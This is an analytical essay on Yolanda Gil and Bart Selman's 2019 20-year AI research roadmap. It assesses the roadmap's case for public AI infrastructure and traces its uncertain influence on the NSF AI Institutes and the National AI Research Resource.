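# Yolanda Gil's roadmap for national AI infrastructure and its influence on the National AI Research Resource

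## How the roadmap was written and why it asked for public AI infrastructure

In August 2019 the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. The roadmap asked the federal government to pay for a "National AI Infrastructure" of shared data and software, research challenges, large research centers and real-world test sites, and for AI training at every level of education. The government has since begun to build the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system that gives US researchers and students access to computing, data, software and training. Reading the roadmap now can help show how much of NAIRR goes back to it.

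Gil leads a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute that works on capturing knowledge in a form computers can use. Her own research is on AI for science. In an interview in *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*, she described to Dawson a scientist who arrives in the morning to hear about interesting results that an AI system worked on overnight. When the roadmap appeared, she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. Selman, of Cornell University, was its president-elect.

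AAAI ran the project jointly with the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which brings computing researchers together to set out research agendas. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much academic computing research, also funds CCC.

### From workshops to final text

In the summer of 2018, members of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) decided that AI needed a roadmap like the one they had produced for robotics in 2009, and they enlisted AAAI as a partner, according to the CCC's account of a later conference session. Wright (2018) announced the project that September in *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*. She credited the robotics roadmap with helping to launch a federal program, the National Robotics Initiative, in 2011, and wrote that the AI roadmap was similarly meant to inform federal priorities, including spending on AI research. NSF's computing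 directorate supported the work, and Henry Kautz, one of its division directors, helped to coordinate it.

An agency that might later fund the roadmap's recommendations also helped pay for writing them, and most of the writers worked at universities that stood to gain. They therefore had an interest in what they recommended, though that does not make their argument wrong.

Gil and Selman designed three workshops, each with its own theme and chairs:

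- Integrated intelligence (November 14–15, 2018), under Marie desJardins of Simmons University and Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, dealt with combining separate skills, such as conversation and movement, in one system.
- Meaningful interaction (January 8–9, 2019), under Kathy McKeown of Columbia University and Dan Weld of the University of Washington, dealt with how people and AI systems work together and when people should trust them.
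- Self-aware learning (January 17–18, 2019), under Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, dealt with systems that learn from few examples and can tell when they have seen too few to rely on.

Ninety-one researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organizations took part. They set twenty-year goals, with milestones at five, ten and fifteen years. On January 28, 2019, the chairs presented a preliminary version to more than 500 people at a town hall during AAAI's annual conference in Honolulu. CCC posted an executive summary on March 13 and the full 117-page draft on May 13. *Request Comments on Draft* (Wright, 2019) set a May 28 deadline for comments.

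The final text came out on August 6. The Computing Community Consortium's release notice, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019), credited more than 100 members of the research community. The draft that Gil and Selman circulated in May listed Nina Mishra of Amazon on the steering committee, but the August list did not include her or anyone else from a company.

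### The argument and how it has aged

In the roadmap's fourth chapter, "Major Findings", and its executive summary, Gil and Selman based their case for public money on the kind of research that remained to be done. They wrote that short grants to small laboratories, each under a single investigator, had supported most fundamental AI research since the mid-1980s. Those grants were enough for work on algorithms and theory, but not for experiments that need a steady flow of data from real settings, engineers to keep systems running, and specialists from psychology, biology or public policy. They put this most bluntly in the March summary, writing that the work "requires new facilities that do not exist in academia today."

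The roadmap's evidence was the success of company laboratories, which had the data, machines and staff to run large experiments. Later studies test only the role of the machines, and their findings are mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers large general-purpose models and links greater access to GPUs, the chips that train and run such models, with stronger models and a better chance of publication in top venues. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers from leading language processing conferences and finds that more computing power did not guarantee more influence. Median reported GPU capacity in those papers rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, yet only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Both results can be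 true, because GPUs may help a paper get into a top conference without increasing its later influence.

Neither study addresses the instrumented hospitals, homes and schools that Gil and Selman also had in mind. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) illustrates the need there with the example of a hospital that may hold years of records on a rare condition and have good reason to keep them in-house, while a university has the team to study them but lacks the computing power. The premise looks sound for training large models, and plausible but mostly untried for the physical test sites.

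A shared public computing facility can narrow the gap between universities and companies and still leave most of the gap between rich and poor universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the universities with the most research activity supplied about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

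Gil and Selman also argued that companies held the resources, listing datasets, knowledge graphs (large structured stores of facts), special-purpose computers and big staffs of engineers, nearly all of it proprietary. Of the roadmap's premises, this one has held up best, and the imbalance is now extreme. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Klosowski cites a figure above 90% for 2025, from Stanford's AI Index. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

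Gil and Selman did not expect companies to use these resources for the deepest questions. They wrote that advertising and product recommendation drove most AI research in industry, and that practical, near-term problems would continue to drive it, while academics asked the long-term questions. They pointed to speech recognition, which took four decades of mostly academic research before it was ready to sell. In May they concluded that without answers to foundational questions, industrial applications "have nothing to build upon." By August they had changed this to say that the applications would bring only "limited innovations."

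Even the softer version of the claim has proved wrong. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Hammersley 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). This was not a limited innovation, and it came in pure algebra, a field far from product recommendation.

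Claude does rest on older research, as a defender of the roadmap can point out, and Gil and Selman traced the basic ideas of neural networks to the 1980s. But their forecast concerned answers that were still missing in 2019, and company laboratories did not wait for universities to supply them. A result in algebra is no evidence about the household robots that the roadmap's contributors wanted by 2040, but it bears on their general expectation of slow progress. Gil and Selman wrote that after twenty years AI systems would still be far from general intelligence. In a talk that Selman gave on her behalf in February 2020, Gil suggested that AI might serve as a research assistant by 2035 and as a co-author by 2040, the Computing Community Consortium reported. The 2035 date was at least nine years too late.

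The forecast was wrong, but part of the reasoning behind it was right. Gil told Dawson that the next level of AI capability would take a very long time without spending on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Scale did matter, but companies spent the money that she had wanted from the government.

In the March summary, Gil and Selman also complained that excitement about data-rich machine learning was drawing faculty, students and courses away from other parts of AI. The August executive summary left this complaint out. Later research gives it some support: *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that observed a "narrowing of AI research" as industry's share grew. The narrowing may have left some ideas unexplored, which is hard to measure, but it did not stall progress. Claude, for example, came from data-rich machine learning.

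A better argument for public infrastructure is about ownership. Other mathematicians can check Alpöge's counterexample, but outsiders cannot freely inspect the model that helped find it or the data behind that model. Hammersley noted that Alpöge announced the result in a tweet instead of a preprint, and that he worked inside a company with access to its most advanced models and tools. Frazier and Bharat Chandar write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that OpenAI staff use models months ahead of anything the public can try.

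Companies give academics some access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began a program that offers 10,000 researchers free use of its models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*). *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programs, six of them from AI companies. Six programs' terms did not state how long access would last. In eight or nine programs, the terms did not establish a clear path from the award to the intended research without further action by the researcher's institution. That count is rough because the study's two coding passes often disagreed on this item.

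Lavinda also followed her own case, in which she had won a 25-seat workspace from a provider and asked her university for permission to use it. Eighteen days later she had received an automated ticket but no decision. The university caused that delay, and a public facility would not necessarily fix it. But a seat or a credit only lets a scientist use a finished model on the provider's terms, without taking it apart or seeing its training data, so the reply about closed systems still holds.

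The fourth premise was that universities were losing AI researchers. Gil and Selman wrote that higher salaries, better data and more support staff were drawing faculty into companies, or into posts split between a company and a university, and that the next generation of students would suffer for it. Dan Lopresti, a Lehigh University professor on the steering committee, thought data mattered more than pay. In *Dan Lopresti to Present AAAS Panel on Roadmap*, he told Friedman that people who left for Google or Facebook believed they could do the best research there. If he was right, public data and computers would keep some of them at universities, though they would help much less if salaries were the main cause.

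The trend has continued. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and Frazier describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas. Some researchers also move from industry to universities. Fei-Fei Li, who co-chaired the third workshop as a Stanford professor, had been Google's chief AI scientist until the year before.

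Finally, Gil and Selman listed what other countries were spending on AI, including 3 billion euros in Germany, 1.5 billion euros in France and 1 billion pounds in Britain, which also committed to fund 1,000 PhDs. China had announced at least four AI centers at $50 million a year each and a national laboratory at $1 billion a year. These figures were plans as of 2019, so they don't show what the money achieved. To argue that big public projects pay off, Gil and Selman cited three American examples: the Apollo program ($144 billion), the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion) and LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves ($1.1 billion).

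All of those projects succeeded, which weakens the comparison because successes alone cannot show how often large projects fail. Each also had a goal that everyone could tell had been met, such as a landing or a sequenced genome, whereas "integrated intelligence" has no such goal. This is the weakest part of the case as written, though nothing since has refuted it.

The case for public AI infrastructure in 2026 differs from the one in the 2019 roadmap. It no longer includes the warning that innovation would stall without answers from academic research. But companies now have a stronger hold on data, computers and people than they did in 2019, which adds to the worry about who gets to do AI research and who can examine the results.

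### Reception in 2019 and 2020

Little independent comment on the roadmap exists, and the surviving coverage names no critic. Most of the praise comes from people who took part. In *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference*, CCC's director, Drobnis (2019), called the discussion at the Honolulu town hall "extremely positive." She named one supporter, Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of AI programs that encode experts' knowledge, who told the meeting that the field needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon." His remark supported training more people but did not address research centers or shared facilities.

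The fullest press report was *20 year AI research roadmap calls for lifetime assistants and national labs* (2019), which the technology news site VentureBeat published the day after CCC posted the March summary. It described the proposals at length without objection and criticized only President Trump's American AI Initiative, which it found vague. It also quoted Selman's remark at the town hall that if researchers did not address AI's challenges themselves, others "might force things on us that we actually don't like," a motive the roadmap does not state.

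Four days later, ETCentric's *Industry Roadmap Outlines Path to Continued AI Dominance* (2019) condensed the VentureBeat story. The document was called an "industry roadmap" in the headline, though it was written mostly by academics. When the final text came out in August, infoDOCKET (2019), a news site for librarians, reprinted CCC's announcement under its original title without comment. The longer articles that followed, by Dawson and Friedman, came from Gil's and Lopresti's universities.

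The reason for this silence is unclear. Researchers may have agreed with the roadmap, or they may not have thought a wish list was worth disputing publicly. Some may have disagreed in comments on the drafts, which might explain why the wording softened from "nothing to build upon" to "limited innovations".

In February 2020, Selman and Lopresti presented the finished roadmap at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Seattle. The Computing Community Consortium's account records two questions from the audience. When someone asked how the field would meet its growing need for computing power, Selman answered that many slower processors could meet it by working in parallel, as neurons do in the brain. To the second question, about how to prevent misuse of AI, he replied that government grants should keep funding work on ethics and long-term effects. The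 account records no question about whether public facilities were the right remedy.

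## What the roadmap recommended

In the roadmap's fifth chapter, Gil and Selman asked for a National AI Infrastructure and for a larger, more varied AI workforce. The infrastructure had four parts:

- Open platforms and resources would offer researchers data, software, stores of knowledge, computing and physical test facilities.
- Community-driven challenges would be competitions that ran for years, under rules that researchers revised as the field advanced.
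- National AI Research Centers would each bring several universities together to work on one broad theme.
- Mission-driven AI laboratories would be real hospitals, homes, schools and similar places with the equipment and staff for AI experiments.

Each part would supply something the others needed. For example, research on robots that help older people at home might start in an AI-ready home, where sensors would record how residents moved in rooms and at times they had agreed to. Staff would remove faces and voices, then put the recordings on the open platforms. Researchers would use the recordings to set a challenge, such as picking up a dropped pill bottle, and competing teams would share their software on the same platforms. A research center would oversee the challenge and study the harder problems behind it. Some of the center's researchers would then spend time at the home to test the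 new methods and see what still went wrong.

The four parts depend on one another, so any built without the others would be weaker. A laboratory would lose its visiting researchers if there were no centers, and a challenge without a laboratory would need realistic data from somewhere else. Yet chapter 5 does not rank the four, so it gives little help to an agency that can fund only one.

### Open platforms and resources

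The platforms were meant to spare research projects from collecting data and building basic software from scratch. Gil and Selman wanted everything on them to be AI-ready, open and composable. AI-ready meant that AI researchers could use it with reasonable effort. Someone might first have to clean a dataset, for example, or connect it to computers for testing algorithms. Open meant that it carried a standard license, so that anyone could inspect how it worked, and reuse and extend it within the license's terms, which might still restrict commercial use. Composable meant that it followed common standards, so that a speech recognizer from one laboratory would work with planning software from another.

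The roadmap described the public datasets of 2019 as too narrow. Most were for classification, or sorting things into categories, which is a small part of what AI systems need to do. Researchers had tended to collect whatever was easy to gather and share, mainly images and text, and to favor data that showed off an algorithm over data that would help solve people's problems. There were many collections of pet pictures but few of sensor readings from self-driving cars, to-do lists or interactions between people. Scientists and government agencies had plenty of other data, but AI researchers often could not find it or understand its format.

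The roadmap's criticism of narrow datasets is hard to reconcile with its own history of the field. Gil and Selman credited ImageNet, a large set of labeled images with a classification task, with helping to bring about the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, so a narrow dataset can evidently matter a great deal. Their criticism is more convincing as a list of what was missing.

Much of the missing data, though, was data that people have good reason to keep private. Gil and Selman hoped for large datasets from doctors' offices and therapy sessions, and from children and elderly people. They noted that such data took years to obtain and that only a few groups had any. They proposed proper consent, privacy rules and more research on how to manage sensitive data. But they also wanted anyone to be able to inspect what was on the platforms, which would rule out records such as therapy sessions.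 The chapter contains no rule for when privacy should override openness.

Gil and Selman warned that public repositories are expensive to maintain over the long term, and noted that Google had shut down a widely used open data service within months. They asked for safeguards to keep publicly funded data public, but did not propose a permanent source of funding.

### The Open Knowledge Network

The roadmap's most ambitious recommendation on platforms was the Open Knowledge Network, a public store of facts in a form that computers can use. Large companies already had private stores, called knowledge graphs, which link entities such as people, products or places. Gil and Selman cited figures of 1 billion entities and 70 billion assertions about them for Google's graph, and 2 billion entities and 55 billion assertions for Microsoft's. These graphs served search and advertising, and left out much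 of science and the common sense that a household robot would need.

The public network would accept contributions from many sources and record where each fact came from and the context in which it holds. For instance, a person is a college student for only a few years, and seagulls are common on the coast but not inland. The network's format would also have to allow for growth, because links between entities capture only simple knowledge. In the roadmap's third chapter, Gil and Selman listed harder kinds of knowledge, including causes, moral norms and what things look or taste like. They cited an estimate that everyday cultural knowledge alone amounts to about a billion facts, far more than most reasoning software had handled.

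Gil and Selman took the network's main features from an earlier federal workshop. *Open Knowledge Network* (2018), a summary from NITRD, the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies, describes meetings on the idea from July 2016 and a workshop in October 2017, more than a year before the first roadmap workshop. The roadmap gave an existing idea a wider audience, so any later federal work on a knowledge network could just as well have come from those meetings as from the roadmap.

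People at the 2017 workshop expected an effective network to drive the next wave of AI breakthroughs, and Gil and Selman repeated the forecast. The next wave came instead from large language models, which learn facts from enormous amounts of ordinary text without relying on a public network of this kind. A store of facts with sources and dates could still play a much smaller role by helping people check a model's answers.

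### Testbeds

The platforms would also include testbeds, where researchers can try out and compare AI systems. Gil and Selman wrote that researchers stay away from a testbed if its task is too hard for current methods, and make "illusory progress" that disappears outside the laboratory if the task is too simple. A good task allows partial success and gets harder as methods improve, so its designers have to keep working with the people who use it. Gil and Selman wanted top conferences and journals, which they said gave little credit for that work, to give it more.

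The roadmap described testbeds for three kinds of research. One would support the study of conversation and other interaction between people and machines. Another was for personal assistants that would help a user for decades with everything from work to health. Companies ran the existing assistants and kept the data, so academics could not experiment on them. In the open version, users would own their data. The third, for robotics, would have real rooms full of cameras and microphones, technical staff to maintain them, and a way for researchers to run experiments remotely. Because a robot may need months or years of practice to learn a skill, the roadmap also called for detailed simulations in which robots could train faster.

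### Recurring challenges

Gil and Selman were dissatisfied with the usual AI competitions. Contests with million-dollar rewards, such as the X Prize and the DARPA Robotics Challenge, attracted clever entries that did not generalize. Contests with a shared dataset and a scoreboard dealt with small, unconnected problems.

Their model was RoboCup, which began in 1993 to advance robotics through soccer. Its organizers want a team of humanoid robots to beat the World Cup champions by the middle of this century. The participants in each league elect a committee, which revises the rules each year as needed to advance the research. Competitors explain the ideas behind their entries at an annual symposium, and many teams build simulators and other tools together. By 2019 the community had more than 1,000 people and had added leagues for rescue, household and industrial robots.

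The national challenges would follow the same cycle of competing, sharing methods and rewriting the rules. Competitors would also help develop the measures of progress. They know the field best, but they have an interest in tests that their own methods can pass. The roadmap is inconsistent about who defines the challenges. Chapter 5 says that AI researchers "rather than outsiders" agree on what the challenge is, while the executive summary says that they set the challenges together with experts from the field of application. The summary's version looks safer, since a nurse or a teacher is more likely to notice that a winning system would be useless at work.

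### Centers and laboratories

Gil and Selman gave staff numbers and budgets only for the centers and laboratories. The totals and per-person amounts below are calculated from their figures.

| | National AI Research Center | Mission-driven AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 full-time faculty | 50 permanent AI researchers |
| Visitors | 50 fellows from universities and industry | 50 researchers from the centers |
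| Engineers | 200 | 100–200 |
| Others | 500 students | 100 domain experts and support staff |
| Total people | 850 | 300–400 |
| Research budget | $100 million a year | $100 million a year, with a separate budget for operations |
| Duration | At least 10 years | Several decades |
| Budget per person | About $118,000 a year | About $250,000–$333,000 a year |

Each center would focus on a theme, such as trustworthy AI or robots that assist people. A small core of universities would run it with many affiliates, which could include community colleges and schools. The Computing Community Consortium (2020) recalled this proposal when NSF announced new AI institutes a year later.

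The proposed centers were several times larger than existing ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a privately funded laboratory that Gil and Selman used for comparison, had about 100 researchers and support staff. The centers' staffing was also unusual, with two engineers for every professor, whereas most academic projects supported two or three faculty members. This ratio fits Gil and Selman's diagnosis that universities lacked the staff to build and maintain large systems.

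A center would cost $1 billion over ten years, or about $118,000 a year for each person. That would have to cover computing and other infrastructure as well as pay, which looks tight. The national laboratories that Gil and Selman offered as models had far more per person. SLAC, the particle physics laboratory at Stanford, had a budget of over $430 million for about 1,500 people, or roughly $287,000 each. A center could match that only if its 500 students cost nothing. The plan could still work if universities kept paying part of their professors' salaries, but Gil and Selman did not discuss this.

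Gil and Selman were also inconsistent about how long the funding should last. The main text of chapter 5 gives the periods in the table, but the executive summary recommends "decade-long" funding for both centers and laboratories, and a diagram in chapter 5 shows "multi-decade" funding for both, much as their May 2019 slides did. One laboratory would receive $1 billion over ten years or $3 billion over thirty, excluding any operating costs.

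### The AI-ready hospital

No mission-driven AI laboratory existed in 2019. Gil and Selman's most detailed example was the hospital. They wrote that AI researchers interested in hospital care mostly studied old records because it was hard to get access to current patients or busy clinicians. Some of those studies led to pilot projects, but full trials were rare and usually took many years to happen.

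In an AI-ready hospital, AI researchers would help design the computer systems so that experimental programs could read and add to patients' records. The hospital would employ clinicians, trial specialists and engineers to help researchers choose problems, plan experiments and extract data. A team could then try out a program that warns ward staff when a patient is declining, and learn whether nurses acted on the warnings, which it could not learn from old records.

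Gil and Selman acknowledged that such a hospital would raise ethical problems. They asked whether patients could opt out and whether this could be the only hospital in an urban neighborhood or a rural area. They also mentioned privacy and whether clinicians would have to take part.

The roadmap partly answered the first question, since researchers would have access only to patients who had agreed to a given study. But a patient who refused would still be in a hospital whose record systems and routines serve research. Someone with another hospital nearby could go there instead, so the question about location is the harder one. The roadmap also called for AI-ready hospitals in diverse places, so that the resulting systems would work for all kinds of patients. This makes the location question harder still, because some of those places may have only one hospital.

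The protections for homes are more specific. Software would replace residents' faces with abstract figures where possible, and researchers would get written transcripts instead of audio. AI-ready schools would follow federal student privacy law and could strip names from data on site. The schools would also have agreements in place for students to take part in experiments. Gil and Selman had asked whether patients could refuse, but they did not ask this about students when discussing schools.

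### Training the workforce

Gil and Selman listed eight workforce recommendations, several of which overlap. The first was for AI courses at every level, from elementary school to professional certificates, with free materials and training for teachers. Undergraduates in any subject should be able to add a minor in AI, and some of the courses should not be highly technical. They recommended teaching ethics throughout the computer science curriculum instead of in a separate course.

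Three more recommendations were for work across disciplines: joint study of AI with fields such as law and medicine, research on AI ethics and policy, and research on how AI changes jobs. The roadmap placed AI safety under ethics and policy and defined it as systems engineering that makes AI reliable and predictable, prevents damage, and lets people monitor and control the resulting systems. Gil told Dawson that many AI systems were going into use without any safety engineering, and that the roadmap recommended new degrees and careers in the subject. She worried first about the people who deploy and operate AI, while many safety researchers now worry at least as much about the systems themselves.

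Gil and Selman proposed multi-year fellowships and early-career grants to keep researchers in universities. They argued that the rate of breakthroughs would be proportional to the number of researchers with advanced degrees. They offered no evidence for this, and they assumed that people would continue to do the research.

For groups underrepresented in AI, the roadmap recommended practical help, including childcare, mentoring and programs that ease the move from high school to college. It noted that a disproportionate number of minority students attend high schools with no computer science courses.

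The last two recommendations were for people without a research degree. AI engineers would set up and run large systems. Gil and Selman expected the technology to change quickly and wanted engineers to learn how to keep up. Technicians would collect, clean and label data, for example by marking the conversations in which a voice assistant had failed so the system could learn from them. In the interview with Dawson, Gil added robot repair to the technicians' work and suggested that some could qualify with a high school diploma in AI. Retraining programs would prepare workers from declining technical jobs for both kinds of work. Gil and Selman set no target numbers or budget for any of the eight recommendations.

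### Total cost and control

In the executive summary, Gil and Selman wrote that the new initiatives "cannot come at the expense of existing programs," which they also wanted to expand. Agencies were already turning down competitive proposals for lack of money. The condition on existing programs protected the small grants that most academic AI research depended on. It also left few academics with a reason to oppose the plan, which may help explain why it met so little public criticism.

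The executive summary, findings, recommendations and conclusions give no total cost and no number of centers or laboratories. Chapter 5 names six possible themes for centers and describes five settings for laboratories. One center for each theme and one laboratory for each setting would cost roughly $1.1 billion a year, or $11 billion over ten years. That is about twice the cost of the Human Genome Project, which Gil and Selman's May 2019 slides list as $5 billion in 2019 dollars. The estimate excludes the platforms, the challenges, the training and the laboratories' operating costs. Gil and Selman may have had more or fewer centers in mind.

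In the same parts of the roadmap, Gil and Selman did not state how much computing power researchers should get. They wrote that progress in AI depends on advances in computing, and listed computing and cloud services among the basic components of the platforms. But they gave the subject only a few lines, in a chapter with whole sections on the knowledge network and robot testbeds. The missing figure is one of the plan's more serious gaps, because typical academics now share a handful of GPUs.

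Gil and Selman called the laboratories "government organizations" in the March draft, but in the final version they dropped that description and offered several models for how the laboratories could be run. SLAC belongs to the Department of Energy and has close ties to Stanford. A nonprofit consortium of universities runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research with NSF money, and the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The research centers would oversee the challenges relevant to their themes. Gil and Selman named no operator for the platforms or for the infrastructure as a whole, so it was unclear who would decide which researchers got access.

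## How far the roadmap shaped the NSF AI Institutes and the NAIRR Task Force

Two federal programs resemble parts of the roadmap. The National AI Research Institutes (the NSF AI Institutes), which NSF and partner agencies have funded since 2020, look like small versions of the proposed research centers. NAIRR partly overlaps with the proposed open platforms. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because many people in 2019 wanted more money for AI research and wider access to data and computers. The evidence would be stronger if the roadmap's authors or their documents reached the officials who made the decisions. A citation in an official text would be better still, although agencies also cite reports to support decisions they have already made.

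### The NSF AI Institutes

NSF published its first call for AI Institute proposals (NSF 20-503) on October 8, 2019, two months after the final roadmap came out. In its account of the February 2020 conference session, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) wrote that the roadmap's impact was already visible because the call had cited it. But the call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), does not name the roadmap, its authors, CCC or AAAI. The closest it comes is a remark that "visioning activities in the scientific community" had informed the White House's 2019 strategic plan for AI research, which NSF gave as the basis for the institutes.

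CCC uses "visioning" for its own workshops, so the phrase probably refers at least partly to the roadmap. Hunter (2021) read the program's background this way in *National Science Foundation accepting proposals for new set of National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a post on CCC's blog. She listed visioning activities led by CCC and AAAI among the support for the institutes and linked them to the roadmap. If NSF had put a link to the roadmap behind the phrase, CCC's statement would be literally true, but the acknowledgment would still be faint. When NSF (2020) issued a second call the next August, it kept the phrase and also cited, by name, a report by the President's science advisers.

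The final roadmap also came too late to influence the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which the White House released on June 21, more than six weeks before the roadmap. Only the roadmap workshops and drafts could have. The Computing Community Consortium (2019) noted that public comments had informed the plan and pointed to the comments it had submitted, but those were due in October 2018, before the first roadmap workshop.

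Henry Kautz, the NSF division director who helped coordinate the roadmap, is a better link. The slides for the Honolulu town hall, *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (2019), list him as a co-chair of what appears to be the federal group updating the strategic plan. He would have known the roadmap's main ideas months before its release.

NSF was also planning the institutes that spring. In *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, a webinar for applicants, Donlon and Hwa (2019) traced the program to the strategic plan and to NSF's May 29, 2019, meeting with potential partners. Participants discussed collaboration across universities and disciplines, longer funding and "living labs." In slides dated May 2, Gil and Selman had described their mission-driven laboratories as "living laboratories." The term was already common, so the match is weak evidence of influence,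 but NSF was clearly working on similar ideas at the same time as Gil and Selman.

That makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. NSF officials may have contributed ideas about institutes to the roadmap as well as taken some from it. The roadmap, released in August, is also unlikely to have prompted five agencies to agree on a program and publish a detailed call by early October. More plausibly, it strengthened the case for something NSF already wanted to do.

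The institutes were much smaller than the proposed centers. NSF offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or up to $4 million a year. Gil and Selman had asked for $100 million a year per center for at least ten years, which is 25 times as much per year and at least 50 times as much in total. At the roadmap's rate of about $118,000 per person, $4 million a year would support 34 people, compared with 850 at each center.

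Writing for CCC on the day the call came out, Wright (2019) acknowledged in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!* that the institutes were "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centers. She found this unsurprising given the budget, and added that the institutes could be a "down-payment" on the research capacity the country would need.

The institutes share the centers' basic form. Each brings several organizations together under one leader to work on problems too large for an ordinary grant, and must train students as well as do research. Trustworthy AI was a theme in the first call and one of the roadmap's suggestions for a center. But Donlon and Hwa told applicants that NSF had chosen the themes according to how ready researchers were and which partner agencies had committed money. Those criteria explain a theme like agriculture,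 which the Department of Agriculture funded, better than the roadmap does. NSF also required each institute to have a manager and an outside advisory board, but not the large engineering staff that was the centers' most unusual feature.

In August 2020 NSF announced five institutes and the Department of Agriculture announced two, each with $20 million over five years. NSF did not mention the roadmap in its announcement, which Wright (2020) reprinted in *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*. One of the seven, led by the University of Colorado, planned to build AI "partners" that would join students' discussions in real classrooms. It came closest to the roadmap's AI-ready school, a school rebuilt for research, but it was a research project that worked with schools.

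The program then grew by adding institutes of about the same size. In the second call, NSF planned about eight more for a total of $128 million to $160 million, with contributions from Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel. Hunter counted 18 institutes by October 2021. Even at the first call's maximum of $4 million a year each, all 18 together would cost $72 million a year, less than one of the centers Gil and Selman proposed. Boston University's *Limited Submission Funding Opportunity* (2023) describes a later round in which NSF planned to expand the network over two more years, with partners that included the Defense Department, the Simons Foundation and Capital One.

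### How NAIRR became law

Congress ordered planning for NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed on January 1, 2021, as part of a large defense bill. The act, now a chapter of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), also gave the NSF AI Institutes a basis in law. Its section *National AI Research Resource Task Force* required NSF to set up a task force in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The task force was to study whether NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose how to establish and sustain it.

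The act defines NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students across scientific fields access to computing located alongside publicly available, AI-ready datasets, as well as to educational tools and user support. The roadmap often used the term "AI-ready", and the datasets and tools overlap with its open platforms. The definition does not cover research centers, recurring challenges, or hospitals and homes equipped for experiments.

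Stanford University has a stronger claim to this idea than the roadmap does. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* dates it to late 2019 and credits Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They made their case publicly on March 28, 2020, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*, asking for a task force from government, universities and industry to plan a "National Research Cloud." It would give academics affordable computing, secure access to large government datasets, and expert help. To show why universities could not keep up, they wrote that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot.

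HAI had also organized the leaders of 22 universities to sign a letter to the President and Congress, but accounts differ on when they sent it. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March 2020 that they were holding it back because universities were busy with the pandemic. In June, VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that the universities had sent it the year before. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also describes the letter as submitted. The universities may have sent it after March, but VentureBeat's 2019 date looks wrong because it contradicts the organizers' account.

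The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a similar proposal in the same month. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commission called for a task force led by NSF and OSTP, and for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. It used the name "National AI Research Resource" and cited Stanford's call as a similar proposal. It did not cite the roadmap in its chapter on research, although it recommended another $100 million for the NSF AI Institutes.

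The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, obtained commission records that include material from the roadmap: Gil and Selman's March 2019 summary, their May 2019 slides and the slides from the Honolulu town hall. The records are good evidence that the roadmap reached people who helped to create NAIRR, but they don't show whether those people read the material closely or used it.

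In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich, along with a bipartisan group in the House, introduced bills to create the task force. The commission had published an appendix of legislative language with its recommendations, and the bills' drafters probably worked from its text. The commission had wanted a governing body to "establish strategic direction, make programmatic decisions, and manage the allocation of resources," and the House bill, as reproduced on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, repeats that passage word for word. The Senate bill repeats the commission's request for "resident data engineering and curation expertise" and a "user interface portal."

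Shared wording shows who supplied the text, but the idea could have come from somewhere else. Both Stanford and CCC later took credit. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the institute's deputy director, Michael Sellitto, said that HAI "can take some credit for the idea." Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* describes a year of work with the 22 universities and lawmakers from both parties. Writing for CCC in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, Wright (2021) said that CCC and its parent organization had given "significant input" to policymakers drafting the act, and then described the roadmap.

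Stanford's claim is more convincing because it is specifically about NAIRR, while CCC's is about an act with many other provisions, and CCC's advice may have been mostly about the institutes. Outside accounts also support Stanford's claim. VentureBeat credited Li and Etchemendy with first proposing the research cloud, and mentioned the roadmap only as having raised the ideas of data sharing and "a national center of excellence."

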